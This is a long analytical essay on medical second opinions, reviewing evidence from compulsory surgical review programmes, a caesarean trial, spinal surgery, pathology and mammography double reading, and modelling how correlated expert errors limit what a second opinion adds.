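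These low rates don't show whether the programmes had become useless or had worked by making surgeons more careful. If they had worked, surgeons might start recommending doubtful operations again once the reviews stopped. To find out, researchers would have had to compare later surgery rates in states that ended their programmes with those in states that kept them. Even Michigan's experience could not have settled the question, because the state replaced one form of review with another.

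Rejection rates were lowest in Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota, where Medicaid would not pay for an operation after a negative opinion. Oregon's rate was 0.59 percent. The threat of losing payment may have made surgeons there more careful, but second doctors may also have been reluctant to veto a colleague's operation when the patient could not overrule them. Oregon's programme also covered many operations that nobody would dispute, which lowered the rate. If second doctors had independently rejected even one justified operation in ten, the rate could not have been this low, so they must have either rarely made that mistake or usually deferred to their colleagues when in doubt.

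Wisconsin's evaluations became less favourable over time. The state reported that its second-opinion programme saved $22 for every dollar spent in 1981, but a second evaluation in 1985 found that the programme only broke even. By the time the Inspector General's office reported on a later evaluation, it had examined two operations and found net savings for only one.

HCFA tentatively dropped its proposed rule in 1990. Kusserow had told the Senate there was already enough evidence to act, but he now agreed with dropping the rule because few states had evaluated their programmes recently and the results were inconsistent. By then 34 states without compulsory second opinions relied on reviewing proposed operations or hospital admissions in advance, which is cheaper but doesn't give the patient another doctor to talk to.

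Some programmes survived into the 1990s. *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, 1997) examined 5,601 consultations for members of a service workers' union and their families in 1993 and 1994. The second doctors did not endorse 490 of the operations, or 9 percent, and the benefits were 1.34 times the costs. That ratio was well below those that McCarthy, one of the researchers, had reported in the 1980s.

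### A randomised trial in Latin America

Althabe, Belizan and colleagues finally ran a controlled experiment, published as *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (2004). They matched 34 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico and randomly chose half of them to introduce compulsory second opinions. The hospitals handled 149,276 births during the study. Before the policy began, about a quarter of births in each group were by caesarean.

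London's *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* describes how the policy worked. A doctor who wanted to perform a non-emergency caesarean had to consult another doctor of equal or higher rank at once. The second doctor applied written guidelines and discussed the case with the first, who made the final decision. The researchers compared how caesarean rates changed in the two groups between the six months before the policy began and the six months after.

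Caesareans fell by 7 percent relative to the comparison hospitals. Those that doctors decided on during labour fell by 13 percent, while planned caesareans did not change significantly. Althabe and colleagues estimated that the policy could prevent 22 caesareans for every 1,000 women in labour.

The second doctors agreed with the first 96 percent of the time, and the consultation changed the decision in 2 percent of cases. With about 26 caesareans per 100 births, those changed decisions account for roughly half a caesarean per 100 births. The total reduction was 1.9 per 100, so almost three-quarters of it seems to have come from doctors deciding against a caesarean before they asked for a second opinion.

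| | McCarthy's programmes | Massachusetts Medicaid | Latin American trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations the second doctor did not endorse | 14–18% | 14.5% | 4% |
| Operations stopped by the second opinion | About 9–14% | 1.7% | 2% |
| Total fall in surgery | 10–18% | 23.8% | 7% |
| Compared with | Earlier years | Earlier years | Similar hospitals without the policy |

This is the best evidence for a sentinel effect, but it is not conclusive. *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section* reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.8 fewer caesareans per 100 births. The consultations themselves could explain a reduction of 0.5 per 100, which is more than the low end of that interval, so the sentinel effect might be zero. The hospitals with the policy also started with a higher rate of caesareans during labour, 17 percent of births compared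 with 15 percent in the hospitals without it. If some of that difference was temporary, their rate would have fallen a little without the policy.

Doctors may also have learned from the guidelines. A doctor who has heard a colleague apply the same rules to several slow labours might decide differently next time, even if nobody is checking. This would suggest that a hospital could get some of the benefit from training alone.

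*Preventing unnecessary caesarean sections* (Porter and Bhattacharya, 2004), a commentary in the same issue of *The Lancet*, called the benefit "marginal" in its title. That seems fair for a single hospital, which would have to arrange a consultation for every non-emergency caesarean to prevent about one in fourteen. Just over half of the doctors in the hospitals with the policy thought it was effective. Most would recommend it for public hospitals, and 87 percent considered it feasible there, compared with 41 percent for private hospitals.

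The result may not apply directly to other surgery. The second doctor was already in the building, so the patient didn't have to travel or wait. But he was a colleague of the first, and might have been less willing to contradict him than an outsider would have been.

### Spinal surgery in California

California tried compulsory second opinions for injured workers after a 2003 law. Many people believed surgeons were performing too many back operations, and researchers found that spinal surgery for work injuries was 60 to 110 percent more common there than nationwide. Under the new process, an employer who objected to a proposed operation could require the worker to see a specialist the state assigned at random.

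Hospital admissions for back surgery in these cases fell from 10,012 in 2001 to 8,065 in 2005, according to CHSWC (2007), the state's commission on workers' compensation. The decline started well before the programme did, and its pace did not change afterwards, so a simple before-and-after comparison might have wrongly credited the programme with much of the fall. The same error could have affected the Massachusetts estimates.

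The commission also had a better comparison. Researchers at Berkeley surveyed workers from cases where the compulsory second opinion process went ahead and from cases where the state rejected the employer's request because the employer had missed a deadline or made another procedural mistake.

| | Request failed | Compulsory process |
|---|---|---|
| Worker received a second opinion | 87.6% | 91.5% |
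| Second doctor agreed with surgery | 65.9% | 71.4% |
| Worker had spinal surgery | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| Worker was back at work | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| Change in back condition (1 = much worse, 5 = much better) | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Only the difference in returning to work was statistically significant. The commission thought this was most likely because the compulsory process took longer, so workers who went through it had less time to recover before their interviews. It recommended either abolishing the process or keeping it only for workers whose employers had refused to approve surgery.

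Almost everyone in both groups had a second opinion, so the survey doesn't show that second opinions have no effect on surgery. Employers could also use other reviews to question an operation, so the process added little to what they were already doing. The survey included only workers whose surgeon had recommended an operation, so it couldn't detect a sentinel effect, in which the new process deters surgeons from recommending surgery in the first place. The only evidence on a sentinel effect is the overall trend, which shows no sign of one.

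Insurers have continued to try second opinions for back surgery, with inconsistent results. The review *Second opinions for spinal surgery* describes two such services. Surgery fell 29 percent after one began, from 2.7 to 1.9 operations per 1,000 members, but rose 9 percent over five years with the other. Neither figure shows how much surgery would have changed without the service.

### What happened to patients who did not have surgery

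A fall in surgery benefits patients only if they did not need the operations. The early programmes mostly recorded whether patients had surgery later. McCarthy followed some patients for as long as five years, and most of those whose second doctor had not endorsed the operation never had it. Among the 490 union patients whom Worner and colleagues studied, 62 percent had no operation in the next two years. Many negative opinions therefore did not just delay surgery, but these figures don't show whether the patients were still in pain.

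Abt examined patients' health in Massachusetts and found that the second opinions had no significant effect on it. This is reassuring about patients who changed their minds after a second opinion, but they were few. HCFA estimated that more than 90 percent of the reduction in surgery came from patients whose surgeons never recommended an operation. These patients did not enter the programme, and Abt did not study what happened to them. Abt's project director told Kusserow's office that there was a "good chance" the effect on them was also insignificant, because nothing suggested otherwise.

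The evidence from heart surgery is equally limited. A Harvard cardiologist told the senators about 75 patients who had avoided a recommended bypass. After an average of 18 months, one had died. But nearly all had sought the second opinion themselves, and he had judged them medically stable, so they were probably healthier than most bypass candidates.

The caesarean trial provides better evidence because it covered everyone who gave birth in the hospitals, including women whose doctors never proposed a caesarean. Stillbirths, deaths among newborns and mothers, and admissions to intensive care changed about equally in the two groups of hospitals. Women in both groups were about equally satisfied with their care. But deaths are rare, so even a trial of this size could have missed a small increase.

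In California, workers who had spinal surgery reported much more improvement in their health than those who did not, but were much less likely to be back at work. Any conclusion from this is hard to draw because the two groups presumably differed before surgery, and people need time to recover from a back operation. The survey took place about a year after the original recommendation, and the commission suggested following the workers for another year.

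### Germany's new requirement

Germany has a statutory right to a second opinion, and many German insurers also run their own programmes. Many of the studies of second opinions lacked a control group, so *Analysis of second opinion programs*, a survey of these insurers, is too confident in stating that second opinions have been shown to reduce surgery. *Effects of a medical second opinion programme on patients' decision* (Weigl, Pietzner and colleagues, 2021), a study of a programme for Bavarian patients advised to have a knee replacement, described the effects of second opinions before elective surgery as still largely unknown.

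Germany's law of July 2026 makes second opinions compulsory for some operations, which will move the country closer to the Massachusetts model. If the Massachusetts estimates are a guide, few patients will cancel an operation because of the second opinion, and any large reduction in surgery will require surgeons to recommend fewer operations.

German surgeons may have less reason to adjust to mandatory second opinions than American surgeons did in the late 1970s, if they are already used to insurers and hospitals reviewing their work. But the new German requirement should be easier to evaluate. It will extend to more operations each year, so researchers can compare operations that already require a second opinion with similar ones that do not yet, provided they start collecting data before surgeons begin to adjust.

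## How often does a second opinion change the diagnosis, and is it right?

In the compulsory American programmes, the second doctor usually agreed that the patient needed the operation. Other second opinions change much more. Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, reported that as many as 88 percent of patients who come for a second opinion leave with a new or refined diagnosis. Its researchers examined the records of 286 patients whom primary care staff had referred to its general internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010. The clinic confirmed the original diagnosis in 12 percent of cases, refined it in 66 percent, and replaced it with a completely different one in 21 percent.

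The 88 percent figure overstates how often the first diagnosis was wrong. If a nurse refers a patient with "anaemia, cause unknown" and the clinic finds a bleeding ulcer, the clinic has done something useful, but the nurse wasn't wrong. The 21 percent figure is a better guide to error, but it applies only to patients whose doctors or nurses had already decided to seek help.

Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015), in *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program*, studied a much larger group of patients, who had sought second opinions themselves. American employees could request a free second opinion through their employer, and specialists reviewed their medical records. In 6,791 cases, the specialists changed the diagnosis 14.8 percent of the time and the treatment 37.4 percent of the time. A little over 40 percent of patients had at least one change, and some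 had both.

Treatment probably changed more often than diagnosis because doctors can more reasonably disagree about treatment, as with slipped discs. Many of these patients also came mainly for help choosing a treatment. Among the 588 cancer patients in the same programme, the specialists changed 5.1 percent of diagnoses but 27 percent of treatments.

### Why the figures vary so much

*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 articles, 17 of which compared first and second opinions. In the broader studies, second doctors confirmed the diagnosis in 50 to 57 percent of cases and changed it in 13 to 15 percent. In the rest, they clarified it or the result was less clear-cut. At an eye hospital, the two opinions agreed about surgery 68 percent of the time.

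According to the review's abstract, a discrepancy could have had a major effect on the patient in up to 58 percent of cases. This figure comes from a single Dutch study of 188 people with lung cancer, where 53 of the 91 discrepancies were that serious. As a share of all 188 patients, the figure is 28 percent.

*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed 60 publications on cancer and found that second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12 to 69 percent of cases. Jahanzeb thought the results varied too widely to support firm conclusions.

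Some of the spread comes from how studies define a change. *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment* reports on 470 patients who had not yet started treatment. The two opinions differed in some way for 45 percent of them, but only 29 percent had a major discrepancy. In the lung cancer study, the second doctors changed 9 percent of diagnoses, 13 percent of cancer stages and 37 percent of treatment recommendations. A hospital could therefore make second opinions look more or less useful by choosing which of these figures to report.

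How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis also depends on which patients get one. Lijnen, Vierling and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical impact of routine second‑opinion reading of [¹⁸F]FDG‑PET/CT*, studied two Dutch cancer centres that routinely reread the scans of all bladder cancer patients sent to them by other hospitals. Among 600 consecutive patients, the second reading made an important change to the assessed stage of the cancer in 5.5 percent and to the recommended treatment in 3.7 percent.

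Yee's *Second image interpretations change patient management* describes 29 studies of second image readings. The share of scans on which the two readings differed ranged from 20 percent for trauma scans to 44 percent for body scans, and the patient's care changed almost 20 percent of the time. Lijnen and colleagues think that many earlier studies of the kind of scan they examined exaggerated the benefit of second readings because doctors had requested them only in difficult cases.

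Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lijnen and colleagues ignored small discrepancies, and their second readers had seen the first report, which may have made them more inclined to agree. First readings also seem to have improved, since important discrepancies at the larger of the two centres fell from 8.4 percent of patients in 2015–2020 to 3.3 percent in 2021–2024.

Who asks for the second opinion has a less consistent effect on how often the diagnosis changes. In an American study of 684 men with prostate cancer, which Jahanzeb summarises, the diagnosis changed in 41 percent of cases when the urologist requested the second opinion and in 25 percent when the patient did. That makes sense if doctors are better than patients at recognising a doubtful case. But in the breast cancer study, discrepancies were about as common when patients asked as when doctors did.

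Some disagreements never reach the records. Dutch cancer specialists told interviewers that they avoided mentioning minor differences to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. Published change rates for informed second opinions may therefore be too low, at least for minor differences.

### A change is not a correction

Like the nonconfirmation rates of the surgical programmes, these figures don't show how often the second doctor was right. Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lump is cancer, correctly 90 percent of the time, and make their mistakes independently. Of 100 patients, they will both diagnose 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and they will disagree about the other 18. The second doctor will be right about half of those 18. If all 100 patients follow the second opinion, 18 will get a new diagnosis, but the number with a wrong diagnosis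 will still be 10.

The next table keeps the first doctor at 90 percent and varies the second doctor's percentage. It again assumes that all 100 patients follow the second opinion.

| Second doctor's accuracy | Diagnoses changed | Errors removed | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34 | 7 | 27 |
| 90% | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 95% | 14 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The worst of these doctors changes the most diagnoses, so a high change rate could just as well be a sign of a bad second opinion as a good one.

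Disagreement is still useful because it identifies which cases to re-examine. Those 18 patients include 9 of the 10 whom the first doctor got wrong. If a third doctor, as good as the others and independent of them, settles the 18 disputed cases, she corrects about 8 errors and introduces about 1, so wrong diagnoses fall from 10 to 2.8. Most of the benefit in this example comes from how the disagreement is settled. The actual gain is smaller because real doctors' mistakes overlap.

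Most research on patients who seek second opinions measures how often the two opinions differ but doesn't establish which was right. According to a US government summary of the study by Meyer and colleagues, it is unclear how often the second opinions were correct. Jahanzeb describes a survey of 238 men with prostate cancer and their urologists, in which recommendations for surgery rose from 71 percent in first opinions to 91 percent in second opinions. The rise included men with low-risk cancers, which often need no immediate treatment, so it would be odd to count all of these changes as corrections. Perhaps men who wanted an operation looked for a surgeon who would do it.

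Guidelines provide a rough check, since they don't depend on either doctor. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancers, 35 percent of the first recommendations did not follow guidelines, and the researchers judged that the second opinion improved care in 57 percent of cases. This is better evidence than knowing only how often second opinions differ from first ones. But a good doctor sometimes has a reason to depart from a guideline, and following one doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

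In the study by Lijnen and colleagues, the second reader staged the cancer differently in 33 patients. For 25 of them, a later tissue sample or a clear enough course of illness helped establish the correct stage. This evidence supported the second reader in 20 cases and did not in the other 5. That is a good record for specialists reviewing scans from ordinary hospitals, but the sample is small and the researchers warn against treating it as a measure of accuracy. They also did not check the 567 scans on which the readers agreed, where both could have been wrong.

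### Pathologists against a panel of experts

To count errors properly, researchers need a reference standard for every case, meaning the best available judgment of the right answer. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, created one for each of 240 breast tissue samples. Three eminent pathologists each examined every sample alone and then met to agree on a diagnosis. The researchers then sent sets of 60 samples to 115 ordinary pathologists in eight American states, who did not know anyone else's diagnosis.

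The pathologists chose among four categories. Benign tissue is harmless. Atypia means abnormal-looking cells that raise the risk of later cancer. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), cancerous cells are still confined to a milk duct, and in invasive cancer they have spread beyond it. Of the 6,900 diagnoses, 75 percent matched the panel's.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Too severe | Too mild | Panel members' own first diagnosis agreed |
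|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

The test was harder than ordinary work because the researchers deliberately included many samples of atypia and DCIS, and the pathologists saw only one slide from each patient and could not order further tests. An ordinary laboratory should therefore make fewer mistakes overall. The results for each category are more relevant to a patient than the overall error rate, and a woman diagnosed with atypia has good reason to ask for another opinion.

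The last column of the table also shows how reliable the reference standard is. Before they met, the three experts all agreed on only 75 percent of the samples. Elmore and colleagues found no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the other pathologists' did. In 17 cases, the panel had been divided and most participants disagreed with its verdict. Replacing the panel's answer with the most popular one in those cases hardly changed the results. So the panel was not eccentric, but an "error" in this study means disagreement with expert opinion, and the experts themselves were unsure about atypia.

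Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used the same diagnoses to simulate second opinions. For each sample, they took every possible group of three pathologists who had examined it. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third decided, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis was used. In total, they simulated more than five million cases.

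When every sample got a second opinion, the error rate fell from 24.7 to 18.1 percent. Overly severe diagnoses fell from 9.9 to 6.0 percent of the total, and overly mild ones from 14.8 to 12.1 percent. These are net reductions, because in some groups the second and third pathologists must have outvoted a first who was right. The published rates don't show how often this happened.

This improvement takes roughly 20 extra readings for each error removed. Pairs of pathologists disagreed about 30 percent of the time, so 100 samples require 100 second readings and about 30 third readings, and those 130 readings remove between 6 and 7 errors. An ordinary laboratory has more easy samples, so it would probably need more readings to remove each error.

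Some of the improvement for atypia may come from the rule of taking the middle diagnosis. The three pathologists all gave different diagnoses for 12 percent of these samples, usually benign, atypia and DCIS. The middle diagnosis is then atypia, which matches the panel even though only one of the three chose it. Every strategy still misclassified more than a third of atypia samples.

Laboratories can save effort by reviewing only some samples. When samples got a second opinion only if the first pathologist wanted one or the laboratory's policy required it, the error rate fell to 19.2 percent, almost as low as when every sample was reviewed. Pathologists evidently have some idea of when they might be wrong, since they matched the panel on 82 percent of the samples for which they did not want a second opinion and on 63 percent of those for which they did. Second opinions also improved the diagnoses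 pathologists were confident in, but by less.

About two-thirds of American laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of these require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. In the simulation, reviewing only those diagnoses lowered the error rate to 23.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Pathologists seldom get invasive cancer wrong, so these reviews have few errors to correct. The policy may still be sensible, because the error rate counts every mistake equally, and a mistaken diagnosis of invasive cancer can lead to drastic treatment.

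Reviewing every diagnosis of atypia or worse helps healthy women much more. The share of benign samples that pathologists wrongly classified as something more serious fell from 12.9 to 6.0 percent. But a laboratory that follows this rule never reviews a first diagnosis of "benign", so it can't find disease that the first pathologist missed.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening provides a much larger test of second opinions, with real patients. In England, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions on 401,682 women whose second reader did not know the first reader's decision. They counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at that screening, at the next one,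 or in between.

The readers agreed 96 percent of the time, but high agreement is to be expected because most women have no cancer and most of their mammograms are easy to read. The agreements included 2,925 women whom neither reader recalled, out of the 6,856 who did have cancer by this definition. Not all of these were mistakes, because many of the tumours would have been invisible or not yet there.

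The readers disagreed about 14,262 women. According to Quinn and colleagues' tables, the second reader was right about 8,052 of them and wrong about 6,210. The second reader alone picked up 418 women with cancer, and the first reader alone picked up 262.

This is close to the example of two equally good doctors, in which the second is right in about half of the disputed cases. One would expect this when both readers come from the same pool and have similar training. The second reader seems to have been right more often on the bladder cancer scans, which went from ordinary hospitals to specialists.

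### Rules for settling a disagreement

In England, when the two readers disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called arbitration. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes two readers and an arbiter as the European standard, whereas one reader is the norm in the United States.

Quinn and colleagues' counts make it possible to work out what other rules would have done with the same 401,682 women. The table assumes that the readers would have made the same decisions under each rule, and it counts women with no later records as free of cancer. (It also corrects one misprinted figure in the published tables, which does not fit their own totals.)

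| Rule | Women recalled | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the first reader | 20,563 | 3,513 | 17,050 |
| Follow the second reader | 19,033 | 3,669 | 15,364 |
| Recall if either reader says so | 26,929 | 3,931 | 22,998 |
| Recall only if both say so | 12,667 | 3,251 | 9,416 |
| Arbitration, as used | 15,979 | At least 3,539 | At most 12,440 |

The last row has limits instead of exact numbers because the tables give only the cancers that doctors found at that screening. Even so, arbitration did better than the first reader alone, recalling 4,584 fewer women and catching at least 26 more with cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and Stinton (2018), in *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, had reached the same conclusion from more than 800,000 mammograms, but their data came from the same trial, so this isn't independent confirmation.

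Recalling a woman whenever either reader is suspicious finds the most cancers. Compared with following the first reader alone, it would have found cancer in another 418 women, but it would also have recalled another 5,948 who did not have it. One region of the Netherlands used this rule in practice. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings there. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader added 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

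Whether 530 false alarms are too many for 82 cancers depends on what a false alarm involves. For about 70 percent of the extra women, it meant more scans but no biopsy. Because either reader can recall a woman, the second can never prevent a needless recall by the first, so adding a reader always means more false alarms. This rule suits problems where missing something is much worse than checking it unnecessarily. It would be a poor way to decide on back surgery, since a patient would have the operation if any surgeon recommended it.

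In Norway's breast cancer screening programme, two readers discuss every case that either of them finds suspicious and bring in a third if they can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women. For 697 of the 3,024 cancers that screening found (23 percent), only one reader had flagged the case. A single reader might have missed these cancers.

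The discussions also spared many women further tests. Readers dismissed 30,242 cases that at least one of them had found suspicious. Of these women, 117 developed cancer before their next screening, and the next screening found cancer in another 277. If the programme had recalled them all, it could have found at most 394 cancers earlier, with about 77 extra recalls for each. The number of avoidable delays is probably lower, since some of these cancers may not have been visible the first time.

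Still, the women whom the readers discussed but decided not to recall were more than twice as likely to develop cancer before the next screening as women no reader had flagged. So one reader's suspicion was a sign of higher risk even when colleagues overruled it. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest more individual follow-up for these women, as a compromise between immediate recall and routine screening.

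*Screening mammography*, a smaller study of 54,808 women, shows that discussion can reduce both missed cancers and false alarms. The first reader found cancer in 0.68 percent of the women and raised a false alarm for 2.85 percent. The second found it in 0.63 percent and raised a false alarm for 2.36 percent. When the two decided jointly, they found cancer in 0.78 percent and raised a false alarm for 2.35 percent, so they must often have persuaded each other in the right direction.

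In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, two readers who settled their differences by discussion would have found 37 more cancers than one reader, but they would also have dismissed one that the first reader had spotted. The eight radiologists were not equally good second readers. The two who specialised in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 extra cancers.

This suggests another rule, which is to follow the more specialised expert. In the pathology simulation, pathologists who examined at least ten breast samples a week had an error rate of 21.5 percent on their own, compared with 26.4 percent for the others. A single experienced pathologist was still less accurate than a combined verdict that used a third reader. The combined verdict was wrong 18.1 percent of the time with pathologists of all kinds and 14.3 percent, the lowest rate of any strategy, when all were experienced.

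All of these rules depend on the second reader forming an independent opinion. The pathologists in the simulation worked alone, and so did the mammogram readers whom Quinn, Coolen, Martiniussen and their colleagues studied. In practice, only about half of American pathologists said they usually hide their diagnosis when they ask a colleague for a second opinion. Coolen and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch comparison in which hiding the first reader's decision led to more detected cancers and more false alarms.

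### Outcomes and cost

A more accurate diagnosis should help patients, but few researchers have checked whether it does. Elmore and colleagues did not study what happened to patients, which would hardly have been possible in a simulation. None of the studies that Greenfield and colleagues reviewed had a control group of patients without a second opinion or looked for unintended harm, such as delay.

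Researchers have more often asked patients how they felt. In the employer programme, 95 percent were satisfied, but only 61 percent planned to follow the recommendations. Patients can be satisfied with advice they don't plan to follow, so satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good. Satisfaction may also fade. Patients at a neurology clinic rated their second consultation more highly than their first, but two years later their overall satisfaction had returned to its earlier level.

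For mammograms, the benefit of a second reader depends on which extra cancers that reader finds. In the Dutch region, 59 percent of the extra invasive cancers were of the least aggressive grade, compared with 40 percent of those that the first reader found. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but some of these tumours would never have harmed her, and finding those only exposes her to treatment. A better test would have compared how many cancers appeared between screenings with one reader and with two, but Coolen and colleagues could not do this. They also point out that readers might work differently if no colleague were also reading the scans. If a single reader would be more careful, the comparison overstates the benefit of adding a second.

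Greenfield and colleagues found no study of whether second opinions patients seek for themselves are worth what they cost. At Mayo Clinic, reaching the final diagnosis cost significantly more for patients whose diagnosis changed completely than for the others, probably because their cases were the hardest. The figure leaves out any money the right diagnosis saved later.

The cost of a second reading is easier to estimate in screening. The Dutch programme spent €66 on each examination in 2014, and less than a tenth of that went to the radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, the second added at most about €3.30 per woman. For 99,013 women and 82 extra cancers, this comes to less than €4,000 of reading time per extra cancer, not counting the cost of investigating 530 false alarms. But such a calculation can easily come out the other way. Coolen and colleagues cite a Spanish study in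 which Posso and colleagues judged double reading poor value because the second reader did not find significantly more cancers.

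## How much does a second opinion add when experts share their mistakes?

In the earlier example, a third doctor who settled disagreements cut wrong diagnoses from 10 in 100 to 2.8, but the example assumed that doctors make mistakes independently. Real doctors tend to misdiagnose the same patients, and on a yes-or-no question a second opinion can't expose an error that both doctors make.

### How many errors get past both experts

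Write q for the chance that an expert is wrong, and suppose that both experts are equally accurate. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong with probability q². The error correlation, r, is 0 in that case and 1 if they are always wrong together. In general:

chance that both are wrong = q² + r × q(1 − q)

If a second doctor copies the first doctor's answer for half of the patients and judges the rest independently, the correlation r is 0.5. If he copies nine in ten answers, r is 0.9. Real doctors rarely copy like this, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces the value of a second opinion by the same amount whatever causes it.

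The catch rate is the share of the first expert's errors that the second exposes by disagreeing. On a yes-or-no question there is only one way to be wrong, so the second expert catches an error only by being right:

catch rate = (1 − q)(1 − r)

The table applies this to 1,000 patients and two doctors who each misdiagnose 100 of them. A false alarm is a case where the first doctor is right and the second disagrees.

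| Error correlation | Both doctors wrong | First doctor's errors caught | False alarms | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 of 100 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 of 100 | 45 | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9 of 100 | 9 | 9.3% |

The last column matters to a patient who hears the same diagnosis twice. After one opinion, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong is 10 percent. A second doctor who agrees reduces that chance to almost zero if the two doctors' mistakes are independent, but hardly changes it if r is 0.9.

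Doctors who share their mistakes look more reliable than they are, because they disagree less often. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, two doctors disagree on about 90 of 1,000 patients. Two independent doctors who are each wrong only 4.7 percent of the time would disagree equally often. Counting disagreements can't distinguish the two pairs, which is another reason researchers need a reference standard.

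Quinn and colleagues' figures on English breast screening can be used to calculate r, the correlation between errors, for real experts. The first reader missed 49 percent of the women who had cancer by the study's definition, and the second missed 46 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 23 percent. Both actually missed 43 percent, which gives an error correlation of about 0.8. The second reader caught only 418 of the first reader's 3,343 misses, or one in eight. Some of the overlap in misses comes from tumours that no reader could have seen. Needless recalls overlapped less, with a correlation of about 0.56.

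### Questions with many possible answers

Suppose a laptop's memory is faulty, but one technician blames the battery and another the graphics card. Both are wrong, yet the owner can see that something is amiss because they disagree. When a question has many possible answers, only identical wrong answers escape notice. Wrong-answer agreement, m, is the chance that two experts give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is 1 for a yes-or-no question and close to 0 if there are hundreds of equally tempting mistakes. With this added, the formulas become:

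chance that both give the same wrong answer = m × [q² + r × q(1 − q)]

catch rate = 1 − m × [q + r(1 − q)]

If q is 10 percent, r is 0.5 and m is 0.6, the first technician misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 laptops. The second gets 45 of these right, gives a different wrong answer for 22 and repeats the first technician's mistake for 33. Their disagreement therefore reveals 67 percent of the first technician's errors, compared with 45 percent on a yes-or-no question with the same correlation.

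The 22 owners who heard two different wrong answers are only partly better off. They know that at least one technician is wrong, but choosing either answer won't help them. They need a third opinion or a test that rules out both.

We can't assume that m is usually low, because whatever makes experts wrong together often leads them to the same wrong answer. A doctor who overlooks a rare disease will probably diagnose the common one that resembles it, and a colleague who also overlooks the rare disease will probably do the same.

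### Where shared mistakes come from

In reviewing earlier work, Broomell and Budescu note in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that experts often have similar training, see the same data and use similar methods. The kind of second opinion the patient with sciatica needs depends on which of these causes the shared mistakes.

One reason experts share mistakes is that they rely on the same data. Suppose that 5 patients in 100 have a misleading scan, perhaps one that belongs to somebody else, and that every surgeon who reads it makes a mistake. Each surgeon also makes about 5 mistakes among the other 95 patients, independently of his colleagues. Each is then wrong 10 percent of the time, and the correlation between two surgeons' errors is 0.47. A second surgeon catches nearly all of the first one's independent mistakes but none of those caused by the scans. Twenty more surgeons with the same scans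 would not catch those either, but a new scan might reveal them.

Mistakes that come from shared training are harder to remove. If two surgeons learned to operate whenever six weeks of exercises have failed, and that rule is wrong for some patients, both will wrongly operate on those patients even with perfect records. A doctor from another specialty may be more useful than a better surgeon with the same training.

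The second doctor may also lean on the first one's opinion. In *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues asked 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel to choose treatments for eight imaginary patients, and told some of them what another doctor had recommended. When the other doctor had suggested an intervention, the surgeons who knew this had 44 percent higher odds of choosing a more interventionist treatment, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 59 percent. The neurologists showed no significant effect, and experience made no difference in either specialty.

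This doesn't prove that the surgeons' advice got worse, because a colleague's opinion is evidence and a doctor should give it some weight. But the patient then counts that opinion twice, once when she hears it from the first doctor and again when it influences the second. The second doctor may also agree out of a wish to stay on good terms with the first. Halasy and Shafrin (2021), in *When Should You Trust Your Doctor?*, call this wish "collegial bias" and cite research in which about a third of oncologists believed that relationships between colleagues biased second opinions. A blind second opinion removes both kinds of influence, but not the errors that come from bad scans and shared training.

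### Some cases are hard for everyone

Experts who have never met, learned from different teachers and work from perfect records can still tend to err on the same cases, just because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for computer programs. Engineers had proposed making critical software safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority's answer is used. To predict its reliability, they often assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

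Eckhardt and Lee imagined choosing programs at random from everything that a population of programmers might write. For each input, let θ be the share of those programs that would get it wrong, which is a measure of how hard the input is. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

chance that both fail = q² + variance of θ

The variance of θ is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. This is the earlier formula in another form, because the variance of θ equals r × q(1 − q).

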